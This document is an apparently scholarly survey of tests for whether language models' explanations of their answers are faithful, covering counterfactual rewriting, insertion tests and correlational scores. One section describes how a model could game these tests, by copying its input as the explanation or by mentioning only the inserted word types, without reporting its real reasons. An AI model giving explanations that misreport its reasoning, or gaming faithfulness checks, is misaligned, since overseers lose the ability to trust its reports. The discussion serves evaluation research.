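For ComVE, Atanasova and colleagues kept the statement the model had picked as nonsensical and replaced the other one with the model's explanation. They argue that if the explanation is faithful, the model should pick the same statement again. The test requires no template, so it works for every item.

One pair of statements contrasts visiting a doctor with going to a lawyer to cure a sickness. The model correctly rejected the lawyer statement and explained, "Lawyers do not treat people." When it then had to choose between the lawyer statement and its own explanation, it rejected the explanation because "Lawyers treat people". In another item, it rejected "Monkeys have long necks" because "Monkeys have short necks", and then rejected "Monkeys have short necks" because "Monkeys have long necks".

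These failures reflect badly on the models, but passing the test means little. Suppose the model had explained its rejection of the lawyer statement with "Bananas are yellow". The new input would pair the lawyer statement with that sentence. A competent model would reject the lawyer statement again, so the irrelevant explanation would pass. The test checks only whether the model finds its explanation more sensible than the nonsensical statement, which amounts to whether it accepts the explanation as true.

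Failures are also hard to interpret. The two statements in a normal ComVE pair are nearly identical, so these models had never learned to compare a statement about one person's visit with a general claim such as "Lawyers do not treat people". A simple control, which Atanasova and colleagues do not report, would replace the sensible statement with unrelated true sentences. If a model failed almost as often with those, its failures would mostly be due to the unfamiliar format.

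### Deriving the label the model should give

The reconstructed e-SNLI pairs leave out the original premise. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022) keep the premise and rewrite only the hypothesis, a method they call Faithfulness-through-Counterfactuals (*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*).

The method first extracts two phrases, A and B, and the relation between them given in the explanation. It then substitutes one phrase for the other in the hypothesis and derives the label the model should give if its predictions are consistent with that relation. The examples in the table come from the paper.

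| Original label | Stated relation | Example of the rewriting | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A is the same as B | "The dog is barking at the girl" becomes "The animal is barking at the girl" | Entailment |
| Contradiction | A is not B | "An angry man grills vegetables" becomes "A happy man grills vegetables" | Entailment |
| Neutral | A does not imply B | "The skateboarders are waiting for their turn at a competition" becomes "The skateboarders are looking" (A) | Entailment |
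| Neutral | A does not imply B | The same hypothesis becomes "The skateboarders are waiting for their turn" (B) | Neutral |

The rule for entailment is substitution. If A and B mean the same, swapping them cannot change whether the premise supports the hypothesis. For neutral items, "A does not imply B" means that A holds and B does not follow from it, so the premise should entail the hypothesis worded with A and leave the hypothesis worded with B undecided. Sia and colleagues represent the undecided case with free logic, in which a statement can lack a truth value.

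The rule for contradiction needs an extra assumption. "A is not B" logically implies only that the premise contradicts a hypothesis containing "not B". Sia and colleagues considered such negated hypotheses impossible to test because NLI training data lacks them. They instead assumed that the stated relation is sufficient to explain the label, so replacing A with B turns the contradiction into an entailment.

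The score is 1 minus the distance between the model's label probabilities and the expected label. One version of the distance checks only whether the model's top label matches the expected one. Another, the Wasserstein distance, treats entailment and contradiction as 1 apart and neutral as 0.7 from either. Suppose the expected label is entailment, and a model gives it a probability of 0.6, with 0.3 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction. The distance is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.31, and the score is 0.69.

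### One reason is not every reason

An e-SNLI item quoted earlier shows the problem with the rule for contradictions. The premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick", and the hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The annotator explained that holding a stick involves using one's hands, so the adult is not empty-handed.

The rule replaces "empty-handed" with "holding a stick", so the new hypothesis is "An adult is walking away, holding a stick", and the expected label is entailment. But nothing in the premise supports "walking away", so the correct label is neutral.

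Suppose a model gives the new pair probabilities of 0.95 for neutral, 0.03 for entailment and 0.02 for contradiction. It scores only about 0.32 under the Wasserstein version, although it interpreted both sentences correctly and may have rejected the original hypothesis for the stated reason. A model that overlooks "walking away" and gives entailment 0.9 and neutral 0.08 would score about 0.92.

The e-SNLI instructions made such cases likely because they asked for only one good reason per contradiction. An explanation of a contradiction therefore shows that one part of the hypothesis is false but not whether the other parts are true, so correcting that part may not make the whole hypothesis true.

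A weaker rule would handle this item better. It would require only that the model no longer answer "contradiction" after the rewriting. But this rule fails when a hypothesis conflicts with the premise in two places. In one of Sia and colleagues' examples, the hypothesis is "A dog is sitting on a porch", and the explanation is that a dog can't run and sit at the same time. People judged the rewritten hypothesis, "A dog is running on a porch", to be a contradiction too, presumably because the premise didn't mention a porch. A model could have based its first answer on the conflict between running and sitting, explained this faithfully, and still answered "contradiction" the second time because of the porch.

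### How well the method did with people

Sia and colleagues used a version of e-SNLI in which the original photo replaces the caption as the premise. A small classifier trained on top of CLIP, an image-and-text model from OpenAI, predicted the label. A version of GPT-2 then wrote the explanations with the label as part of its input. GPT-2 had no access to how CLIP reached the label, so the method could at best find explanations that happened to fit CLIP's behavior.

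To validate the score, the researchers asked people to rewrite hypotheses according to human explanations, and other people to label the results. They then measured the probability that a randomly chosen item where CLIP agreed with the human label would score higher than one where it disagreed. A probability of 0.5 would mean the score was no better than chance at separating the two groups.

The main results exclude every item on which most people disagreed with the label the rules predicted. An appendix gives the results without this filter. The table shows the version of the score based on KL divergence, another measure of distance between probabilities.

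| Type of item | People disagreed with the rule | Score's success, filtered | Score's success, all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 46.6% | 0.743 | 0.448 |
| Entailment | 13.3% | 0.747 | 0.579 |
| Neutral, with A | 24.4% | 0.631 | 0.437 |
| Neutral, with B | 28.6% | 0.644 | 0.645 |

Without the filter, the score is no better than chance for contradictions, but with it, the validation is close to circular. On the remaining items, the human label is the label predicted by the rules, so agreement with people measures whether CLIP gave the predicted label on a hypothesis rewritten by a person. The score measures the same thing on a hypothesis rewritten by a program. The researchers acknowledge that the two procedures are similar. Their result mainly shows that the program's rewriting is a fair substitute for a person's.

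They attribute most of the disagreements to bad human explanations, and some of their examples support this. In one, the explanation for why two men are not shooting each other is "Dogs and men are different species", which the rules turn into "Two dogs are shooting each other". But when the e-SNLI team graded its own data, entailment explanations had about twice the error rate of contradiction explanations. If bad explanations were the main cause, the rules should have failed most often on entailment, but they failed least there. The disagreements seem more likely to come from the assumption that a contradiction has only one cause.

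The researchers also checked whether the score falls when the explanations are bad by design. They had the GPT-2 model write explanations from the hypothesis alone, the photo alone or the label alone. The KL version fell from 0.126 with all three inputs to between −0.055 and −0.245. The simple version, the share of expected labels that CLIP gave, changed much less. It was 68% with all three inputs and 65% with the photo alone, when the model wrote its explanations without the hypothesis or the label. Because this difference is so small, the simple version is of little use for judging a single explanation.

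### Searching for explanations that contradict each other

Neither method so far looks for the inputs most likely to expose a problem. In *Make Up Your Mind!*, Camburu and colleagues did this with the best explain-then-predict system trained on e-SNLI. They kept each premise and searched for a new hypothesis that would make the system contradict its earlier explanation:

1. They trained a reverse model that reads a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis to fit them.
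2. They took the system's explanation of a test item and turned it into statements that conflict with it, by removing "not" or by moving its key phrases into another label's template.
3. They gave each conflicting statement to the reverse model, which wrote a new hypothesis.
4. They ran the original system on the new hypothesis and counted a success if its explanation exactly matched one of the conflicting statements.

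In one example, the premise describes a guy in a red jacket snowboarding in midair. The system labeled the hypothesis "A guy is outside in the snow" as entailed and generated the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." Given the new hypothesis "The guy is outside", it output "contradiction" with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside." For another premise, with two women and a man, it generated "Two women and a man are three women."

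The search found 540 distinct pairs of conflicting explanations from 9,824 test items. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic, which gives an estimate of about 443 realistic pairs, or 4.5% of the test set. This is a minimum because the search counted only exact matches. The researchers found no conflicts when they read the system's existing explanations for the first 50 test items, 20 explanations that mention women, and 16 that mention snowboarding.

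Conflicting explanations are a defect, but they can still be faithful. Camburu and colleagues imagine a model that answers questions about a photo of a dog. It might detect the dog when asked about animals but miss it when asked about huskies. "There is a dog" and "there is no dog" would then both accurately describe what the model had detected.

In the system they tested, the network that chose the label received only the explanation as input. When the system answered that the guy was not outside, that input was "Snowboarding is not done outside." The conflict therefore shows that the system used a false claim, not that its explanation was unfaithful. In a model that answers first and explains afterwards, the same conflict could mean either.

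### Why an explanation fails

A test can fail because the explanation is unfaithful, but it can also fail for at least two other reasons. The conversion may be faulty, as in the example of the adult with the stick, or the model may give unstable answers on odd inputs even though its explanation of the original answer was accurate.

One example from Atanasova and colleagues shows how hard it is to tell why a model failed the test. The premise is that a woman is walking her dog and using her cellphone, and the hypothesis is that she is playing a game on it. The model answered "neutral", explaining that using a phone does not mean playing a game. Converting this explanation into a new input gives the premise "A woman is using her cellphone" and the hypothesis "She is playing a game". The conversion is good and the right answer is still "neutral", but the model answered "contradiction", on the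 grounds that she could not do both at once. The first explanation may not reflect how the model reached its answer, or the model may have reasoned that way about the long premise and misread the short one.

Faulty conversions are the easiest to detect. People who have not seen the explanation can label the converted input, and researchers can drop the item if the people's label differs from the expected one. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against bringing human judgment into the test, but here people would judge only the conversion, not the model's reasons. Sia and colleagues' results suggest that this check would remove almost half of the items based on contradictions.

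To account for instability, researchers could shorten ordinary SNLI pairs to the length of the converted ones, without changing their correct labels, and count how often the model's answer changes. Only failures above that rate would be evidence about the explanations. Rewording the converted pair several times would also help, since four "neutral" answers and one "contradiction" would not clearly conflict with the model's explanation.

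Models can also pass these tests for the wrong reason. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that artificial inputs may contain hidden patterns, and that language models tend to prefer text they wrote themselves. In the ComVE test, a model might accept its own explanation because the wording is familiar.

### When the explanation is already an input

The edits that models make to reverse their own answers avoid the conversion problem. Each edited input can be tested without guesswork because it is already a complete test item with a stated expected answer. Two studies from 2025 help to assess the previous section's objection that a good editor could make such edits without any self-knowledge.

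In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) tested seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on six datasets, including MNLI. For MNLI, they picked one of the two labels the model had not given and asked the model to revise the input so that it would produce that label. An edit was valid if the model then gave that label.

They varied whether the model judged its edit in a new session or with its first answer and the editing request still in its context. They also varied whether it could edit freely or first had to name the words that had caused its answer and change only those. The table shows the percentage of valid edits on MNLI.

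| Model | Free edit, new session | Free edit, first answer in view | Named words first, new session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61 | 45 | 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87 | 69 | 91 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 86 | 86 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 84 | 98 | 72 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91 | 91 | 67 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 23 | 29 | 72 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 32B | 72 | 95 | 56 |

These numbers are too unstable to rank the models. Gemma 2 27B goes from worst to middling when it has to name the words first, and Llama 3.1 8B loses almost half of its valid edits. The earlier conversation also changes the verdict on an identical edit, although it should not. A model that can still see the request for, say, a neutral example has been told what the answer should be, so only the new session is a fair test.

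On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, between 0% and 13% of the free edits were valid in a new session. In one problem, a box starts with 2 pounds of jelly beans, its weight triples, it gains another 2 pounds, and then its weight doubles to 16. A Llama model had to change the problem so that the answer became 25. It changed the first 2 pounds to 3, which gives 22, but solved its own version as 26. To get 25, the box has to start with 3.5 pounds. Finding that number means working backwards, so this failure is probably better evidence about the model's algebra than about its knowledge of its own reasons.

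### Valid edits and small edits

An edit that changes the answer may still reveal little about the model. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tests how much models know about where their own answers change, using tasks with few enough possible inputs to run the model on all of them. In one task, the model had to decide whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, given its area and its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, which allowed 1,600 possible houses. The other two tasks were predicting a person's income from age and education, and heart disease from four medical facts.

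The researchers had the model's answer to every input, so they could find the smallest change that would flip a given answer. They compared this change with the one the model proposed. The excess distance is how much larger the model's change was than the smallest one, as a fraction of the whole range.

When the researchers asked only for a change that would flip the answer, the seven models nearly always gave one that worked. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time on all three tasks, but its edits overshot by 16% of the range on income, 42% on houses and 50% on heart disease. When asked to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, it proposed the largest possible house, with five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. Anyone could predict that a model would call this house expensive, so the edit explains nothing about that model.

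When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models often made changes that were too small. On the income task, the average share of valid edits fell from 97% to 36%. Across all tasks and models, 15% of the edits were exactly the smallest possible, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

Mayne and colleagues tested several explanations of this failure:

- **Unstable answers.** They rephrased the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its failed edits failed under every version.
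- **Trouble measuring distance.** The three reasoning models picked the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time, yet still failed at the main task.
- **No attempt at self-prediction.** In 30 samples of its reasoning, a DeepSeek-R1 model never considered what it would answer itself. It wrote about the model as if it were somebody else's.

Telling the DeepSeek model to predict its own answers raised the share of valid edits on the house task only from 21.4% to 23.3%. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

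This strengthens the good-editor objection. Large edits succeed because they rely on general knowledge that the model shares with everyone, and success falls sharply when the edit has to be close to the model's own threshold. However, the tasks are small and numerical, and the newest model tested was o3, so the result may not carry over to current models or to sentences. It also doesn't rule out that other kinds of explanation are informative, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found.

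For e-SNLI or MNLI, nobody can list every possible sentence, so researchers cannot calculate the smallest edit that would work, but they can report how large each edit was along with whether it succeeded. In Dehghanighobadi and colleagues' MNLI results, the valid free edits differed from the originals by about 29% to 45% of the text's length. That is a lot for two sentences, so high validity with edits of that size is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

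### Adding the opposite of the explanation

Another approach leaves the question unchanged and adds a statement that contradicts the explanation. *FaithLM* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a faithful explanation as one whose contradiction shifts the model's prediction. An earlier version (2024) gives the example of a model asked whether the positive poles of two magnets can pull each other closer. The model answers "no", and the explanation is that similar poles push each other away. A second model writes the opposite, "similar poles pull each other closer", and the researchers put this in front of the question. The answer changes to "yes", so they count the explanation as faithful.

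The score is the difference between the model's output with and without the contrary statement. FaithLM also uses this score to improve explanations. A language model writes an explanation, receives its score, and tries again for up to 20 rounds, stopping as soon as the answer flips. In the 2024 experiments, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 explained the answers of two smaller models, Vicuna-7B and Phi-2. The questions included 500 from ECQA. The final explanations flipped more answers than those from two simpler methods.

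The score doesn't use ECQA's human explanations. The researchers used them separately to check how often the generated explanations had similar content, and found that this also improved. They checked the contrary statements on 100 sampled items each from ECQA and COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. Classifiers labeled at most 86% of the ECQA statements and 82% of the COPA statements as real opposites of the explanation, so some of the scores depend on statements that don't contradict it.

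A more basic problem is that the added statement is new information. A model told that similar poles attract should answer "yes" if it follows its instructions, whatever produced its first answer. It might have memorized the answer to this question, without using any fact about poles, and still change its answer. Another model might ignore the statement because it conflicts with what the model learned in training, and its accurate explanation would then look unfaithful.

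The score therefore measures whether the explanation is relevant to the question and whether the model changes its answer to fit what it reads. Repeatedly refining the explanation makes this worse, because it selects the statement whose opposite is most persuasive. A useful control would contradict a good reason that the model had not given, such as the human explanation from ECQA. If this flipped the answer just as often, the flips would not be evidence that the model had used the reason it gave.

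*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses a related test. The model first answers a question with its own explanation included as supporting text. It then edits the explanation as little as possible to support a different answer, and answers the same question in a new session with the edited text. If it switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. A switch shows that the model's answer depends on an explanation in its input, but it is weaker evidence about an answer the model originally gave without one.

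### Are language models better converters than templates?

Sia and colleagues compared two ways of turning an explanation into a new input. The first used templates that extracted phrases and substituted them mechanically, which could turn "The boy is outside" and "A tire swing is usually installed outside" into "The boy is a tire swing". The second used GPT-Neo, an open language model with 2.7 billion parameters, given 20 worked examples per label. They scored the results against human rewritings with METEOR, a measure of word overlap from 0 to 1 that also counts different forms of the same word as matches.

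| Explanations by | Converter | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral, with A | Neutral, with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Templates | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| People | GPT-Neo | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| GPT-2 | Templates | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| GPT-2 | GPT-Neo | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.71 |

GPT-Neo did better than the templates throughout. The templates hardly worked on human explanations of neutral items but did better on GPT-2's explanations, which follow the standard phrases more closely. The METEOR scores overstate how well both converters work. Rewriting usually changes only a few words, so an unedited copy of the hypothesis would already overlap heavily with the right answer.

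GPT-Neo is tiny by current standards. In 2022, even the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 could not do the rewriting in one step, so Sia and colleagues split it into extraction and substitution. Today's models would very likely write fluent conversions in one step, handle explanations that fit no template, and produce the new questions and options that CoS-E needs. Researchers could then test models that explain their answers in their own words, which the template-based tests exclude.

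But better wording would not correct a bad rule for choosing the expected label. Even if the converter wrote perfectly, it would still turn the empty-handed adult into one who is "walking away, holding a stick", and the rule would still require "entailment". The converter would also have to work out which labels the explanation allows, in this case anything but "contradiction". A strong model can do that, but its own answer to the example could then affect the test.

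The choice of converter would also affect the results, as it did when Quan and colleagues translated human explanations into logic. A conversion test needs at least two converters, neither of them the model under test. It also needs people to label a sample of the converted items. If the converters disagree about whether an explanation passes, the item should not count for or against the model.

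## Inserting words and checking whether the explanation mentions them

A test that turns an explanation into a new input depends on the quality of the conversion. Atanasova and colleagues also designed a counterfactual test, which needs no conversion. They insert a word into the input and see whether the model's answer changes. If it does, the word influenced the new answer, so the model's explanation of that answer should mention it.

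In one e-SNLI item, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument with his symphony around him. The hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model answered "neutral" and explained that not all men are tall. When the researchers changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model correctly answered "contradiction". Its new explanation was "A man is not a tall person". The test counts it as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

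### Finding words that change the answer

Most words make no difference to the answer, so the researchers needed a way to find the ones that do. As a baseline, they inserted random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. They took the words from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, and tried four words in each of four positions.

They also trained an editor, a version of T5, to choose the insertions. In training, they hid one to three consecutive words of an input and gave the editor the label that the tested model had predicted. The editor had to restore the hidden words, so it could learn which words go with which label. For the test, they gave the editor a label the tested model had not predicted and had it propose insertions, again four candidates in each of four positions.

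An item counts as a failure if at least one insertion changes the answer and none of the inserted words appears in the new explanation. The researchers tested the same four kinds of system as before, with one model or two and with or without a label to justify, all using T5-base. For each dataset, the table shows the kind of system with the most failures, counting insertions from both the random words and the editor.

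| Dataset | System | Some insertion changed the answer | Of those, explanation omitted the word | Failures among all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Two models, label given | 67.31% | 55.03% | 37.04% |
| CoS-E | Two models, no label given | 67.45% | 87.54% | 59.04% |
| ComVE | Two models, label given | 61.80% | 83.98% | 51.90% |

These results are now of historical interest, since they describe small models that learned to explain from a single dataset. The editor's words changed the answer more often than random words did, on 50% to 60% of e-SNLI items compared with 35% to 39%. But the explanations omitted random words more often than the editor's words in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Atanasova and colleagues suspect this is because random words are rarer in the datasets than the words the editor learned to insert. None of the four kinds of system was consistently the most faithful.

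The researchers warn against reading the totals as the overall share of unfaithful explanations, because the test covers only answers that an insertion changed. The totals also depend on how many insertions the researchers try. Suppose a model mentions each influential word 80% of the time, and five insertions into one item change its answer. If the five cases are independent, the chance that the model omits at least one of the words, and so fails on that item, is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%.

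Researchers still use the original scoring. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports failure rates for e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, both among items whose answer changed and among all items. These rates are comparable only between studies that insert the same number of words per item in the same way.

### Repeating the input gets a perfect score

The original test checks only whether explanations mention influential words, not whether they leave out uninfluential ones. Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model could therefore get a failure rate of zero by copying its whole input as the explanation.

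They also objected that the test detects only changes in the model's top answer. It may count a word as influential if inserting it raises a label's probability from 49% to 51%, but it doesn't count a word that raises the probability from 1% to 49%, a much larger effect.

Their correlational counterfactual test (CCT) deals with both problems. It first measures how far an insertion moved the model's probabilities, using the total variation distance:

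TVD = ½ × (sum over all labels of |probability before − probability after|)

The distance is 0 if nothing changed and 1 if all the probability moved to labels that had none before. In the earlier example about scrawny horses, inserting "joyous" lowered the probability of "neutral" from 75.0% to 4.9% and raised that of "contradiction" from 23.6% to 94.4%. "Entailment" stayed at 0.1%. The distance is therefore ½ × (0.701 + 0.708 + 0), or about 0.70.

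The test then computes the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance (I) and whether the explanation mentions the word (M, which is 1 or 0):

CCT = Σ(I − mean I)(M − mean M) / √(Σ(I − mean I)² × Σ(M − mean M)²)

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is positive if explanations mention words more often when those words had larger effects, and close to 0 if mentions are unrelated to effects. Copying the input into every explanation does not produce a positive result, because every inserted word is then mentioned, so M is always 1 and cannot correlate with the effects.

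### Llama 2 on both tests

Siegel and colleagues compared the two tests on three sizes of Llama 2. They inserted random adjectives and adverbs, trying 20 candidate words in each of four positions. They then used the chat version of Llama 2 70B to judge whether the results made sense, and kept the best 20%. An explanation counted as mentioning the word if it contained the word or another form with the same stem.

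The table gives the results when the models answered first and then explained. "Omitted" is the failure rate on the original test, counting only insertions that changed the answer.

| Model | e-SNLI: omitted | e-SNLI: CCT | ECQA: omitted | ECQA: CCT | ComVE: omitted | ComVE: CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 32.5% | 0.245 | 30.4% | 0.047 | 81.3% | 0.040 |
| 13B | 39.4% | 0.227 | 28.6% | 0.055 | 82.0% | 0.036 |
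| 70B | 29.3% | 0.411 | 24.1% | 0.083 | 70.0% | 0.172 |

ECQA explanations looked the most faithful at every model size on the original test, but their scores on the correlational test were close to zero. The models' ECQA explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned most inserted words whether or not the words had any effect. On e-SNLI, the explanations mentioned an inserted word more often the more it had changed the models' probabilities.

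The e-SNLI scores are still modest, since a correlation of 0.411 means that the size of the effect accounts for about 17% of the variation in mentions. When the 70B model explained before answering, its score fell to 0.304 on e-SNLI and rose to 0.238 on ComVE, so neither order was consistently better. The researchers also tried another distance measure and a rank correlation, and the overall pattern was similar.

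### The phi coefficient

The correlational test needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide for commercial models. In the study of 75 models mentioned earlier, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the distance with a yes-or-no measure of whether the answer changed. The correlation between two yes-or-no variables is called the phi coefficient, so they named this version the phi-CCT.

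The 75 models came from 13 families. Of these, 34 were open pretrained models, which were trained only to continue text. Another 34 were instruction-tuned versions of the same models, trained further to follow requests, and the last seven were commercial models. The researchers evaluated 20,000 insertions per dataset for each combination of model and prompt.

Across all these settings, the phi-CCT predicted 92% of the variance in the original CCT, and the counterfactual test predicted 9%. Ignoring probabilities, which the 2024 paper objected to, therefore made little practical difference. Large probability shifts that left the top answer unchanged were rare. Most of what the correlational test adds comes from counting the inserted words that did not matter.

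For example, suppose researchers test 1,000 inserted words, and 20 of them change the model's answer. The explanations mention 10 of those 20 words and 49 of the other 980.

| | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 10 | 10 |
| Answer did not change | 49 | 931 |

The original test uses only the top row, so the explanations are faithful in 50% of the cases. Phi uses all four numbers. It multiplies the two cells where mention and effect agree, subtracts the product of the other two, and divides by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

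phi = (10 × 931 − 10 × 49) / √(20 × 980 × 59 × 941) ≈ 0.27

If 500 insertions change the answer and 500 do not, and the explanations mention words at the same rates as before (50% and 5%), the calculation becomes (250 × 475 − 250 × 25) / √(500 × 500 × 275 × 725), which is about 0.50. The score nearly doubles, even though the mention rates are the same, because a larger share of the insertions change the answer. In the first case, 49 of the 59 words the explanations mentioned had no effect, so a mention was weak evidence that a word mattered.

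Real insertions resemble the first case more than the second, most of all on ComVE, where the rate of change for Qwen 2.5 72B is 1.4%. Phi scores are therefore hard to compare across datasets or models with very different rates of change.

### Short explanations, long explanations and F-AUROC

Short explanations also have an advantage because inserted words rarely change the answer. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same model writes longer explanations on request, which mention 80% of the influential words but also 25% of the others.

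| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 50% | 80% |
| Other words mentioned | 5% | 25% |
| Phi if 20 of 1,000 insertions change the answer | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Phi if 500 of 1,000 insertions change the answer | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Long explanations always score higher on the original test. On phi, short ones score higher when answer changes are rare, and long ones score higher when they are common. Siegel and colleagues found this effect in Qwen 2.5 72B, which scored higher on both correlational tests when asked for concise explanations than for comprehensive ones. Two models could therefore differ in phi only because one writes more by default.

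Siegel and colleagues treat an explanation as a detector of influential words. They measure how often it mentions a word that mattered and how often it mentions one that did not. Asking for explanations of different lengths gives several pairs of these rates for the same model. They used five settings, from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", including one with no instruction about length.

They plot each pair of rates as a point, with the rate for words that did not matter on the horizontal axis and the rate for influential words on the vertical axis. They add (0, 0) for mentioning nothing and (1, 1) for mentioning everything, draw the outer boundary through the points, and measure the area under it. They call this area F-AUROC, after "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is 0.5 if mentions are unrelated to effects and 1 if some setting separates the words perfectly.

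In the invented example, the short explanations alone give an F-AUROC of about 0.73, and the two lengths together give about 0.82. Both values are the same whether 20 or 500 insertions change the answer, but the estimates are less precise with only 20. If we know only that a model mentioned 10 of 20 influential words, its true mention rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

F-AUROC measures what a model can do across several prompts. It doesn't show the two rates at the default length, which someone reading one explanation at that length needs to know. It also requires a model that follows instructions about length, so Siegel and colleagues computed it only for the instruction-tuned models.

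### What it takes to game each test

Siegel and colleagues also proved how high a model could score on each test even if its mentioning a word were statistically independent of whether the word mattered. They call a test gameable up to that score.

A model can get a perfect score on the counterfactual test, on any dataset, by picking its answers at random and copying the input as its explanation. The explanation always contains the inserted word, so the model never fails, even though the copying has no connection to its answers.

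Neither correlational test can be gamed above 0. If mentions are independent of effects, the true correlation is 0, and the measured correlation approaches 0 as the number of insertions grows. F-AUROC cannot be gamed above 0.5, its lowest possible value. Independence makes the two mention rates equal, so every point falls on the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the area under it is 0.5.

These theorems rule out only strategies that carry no information. Siegel and colleagues warn that a model trained to score well could still learn to mention only adjectives and adverbs, since the test never inserts anything else. It could also list words instead of giving reasons. Either kind of explanation could score well if the model mentioned influential words more often than others, but neither would show a reader how the model used those words.

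### Larger models score higher

Within each family, larger models gave more faithful explanations. All the measures rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC was the most closely associated with it. Larger versions of Qwen 2.5 also did better at every level of detail. They could mention more of the influential words without mentioning more of the others, which a model cannot achieve just by changing the length of its explanations.

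The phi-CCT and F-AUROC use only a model's text, so the researchers could include seven commercial models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini, three versions of Gemini 1.5 and two of Gemini 2.0. These models are smaller or older than today's leading ones, so the study shows the direction of the trend but not how faithful current models are.

The trend has at least two possible explanations. Larger models may be better at reporting what affected them, or they may be better at the task, so that the words that change their answers are increasingly the words a sensible reader would mention anyway.

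### Removing objects from pictures

*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) applies both tests to models that read images. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from a photo instead of inserting a word into text. They compared the model's answers and explanations for the original and edited photos. Their two datasets were SNLI-VE, which replaces SNLI's premises with photos, and A-OKVQA, which has multiple-choice questions about photos.

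The table shows the averages for eight open models. In this version of the original test, higher is better.

| Dataset | Order | Original test | Correlational test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI-VE | Answer first | 0.949 | 0.264 |
| SNLI-VE | Explanation first | 0.895 | 0.129 |
| A-OKVQA | Answer first | 0.951 | 0.303 |
| A-OKVQA | Explanation first | 0.930 | 0.200 |

Scores on the original test are all near the maximum because an example fails only if the answer changes and the explanation omits the inserted word, and few answers changed. On the correlational test, explanations written after the answer scored clearly higher than those written before it for all eight models on both datasets, including when the researchers compared only examples where the answer was the same in both orders.

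Explaining first may weaken the correlation without making the explanations less faithful, because it seems to make answers less stable. In a control experiment on one model, Qwen3.5-9B, the image editor processed the photos without removing anything. The model's probabilities still shifted by 0.035 on average when it answered first and by 0.079 when it explained first. The shift may be larger when the model explains first because a small difference in the reasoning can lead to a different answer. Such shifts have nothing to do with the object, so they would weaken the correlation.

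### How the tests use human explanations

These tests use human explanations as training text for Atanasova and colleagues' T5 models and as examples in Siegel and colleagues' prompts, which had 20 of them in 2024 and 10 in 2025. Model explanations are never scored against the human ones, so a nonsensical explanation in CoS-E can't cause a good model explanation to be marked wrong, but it can teach a model to write bad explanations.

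Example explanations strongly affect how much models write. In the 2025 study, the pretrained models always saw human explanations, because they need examples to write coherent explanations themselves. The instruction-tuned models saw these examples in one condition and examples with only questions and answers in another. The pretrained models wrote explanations about as long as the human ones. Without example explanations, the instruction-tuned models wrote more than people had on e-SNLI and ComVE and less on ECQA. Adding example explanations brought the length of their output closer to that of the human text.

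Mention rates rose and fell with explanation length. On e-SNLI and ComVE, models that imitated people mentioned fewer words of both kinds, influential and not. On ECQA, they mentioned more of both. Pretrained models scored higher on the phi-CCT for e-SNLI, while instruction-tuned models scored higher for ECQA.

Siegel and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning lets users control the length of explanations but does not clearly improve the trade-off between the two rates. Models of the same size often differed mainly in how much detail their explanations gave. Imitating people seems to change how much a model's explanations mention more than how well they identify the words that influenced it.

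*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* found a much larger gap with the original test. On CoS-E, the chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 scored 57 to 59 out of 100, and the pretrained versions scored 14 to 20. But this study also counted an explanation as faithful if the inserted words didn't change the model's answer, so a model could score well because its answers rarely changed. The pretrained models were also shown three examples and the chat models none, which probably affected the length of their explanations. The gap may therefore have little to do with how well the models report their reasons.

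### Does the explanation have to contain the exact word?

As with minimal pairs, searching for the exact word misses explanations that paraphrase it, such as one that says "happy" instead of "joyous". Atanasova and colleagues checked 800 test instances by hand and found no paraphrases of inserted words. This supports exact matching for T5 models trained on short human explanations, but current models choose their words more freely.

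A language model could judge whether an explanation mentions the change. Siegel and colleagues tried this and concluded from early results that it might introduce other errors. The researchers who worked with images did use a language model, which counted synonyms and references to part of an object as mentions. It was correct in 92.2% of 141 checked examples. Removed objects are probably easier to recognize in an explanation than an inserted adverb, so this method may be less accurate on text.

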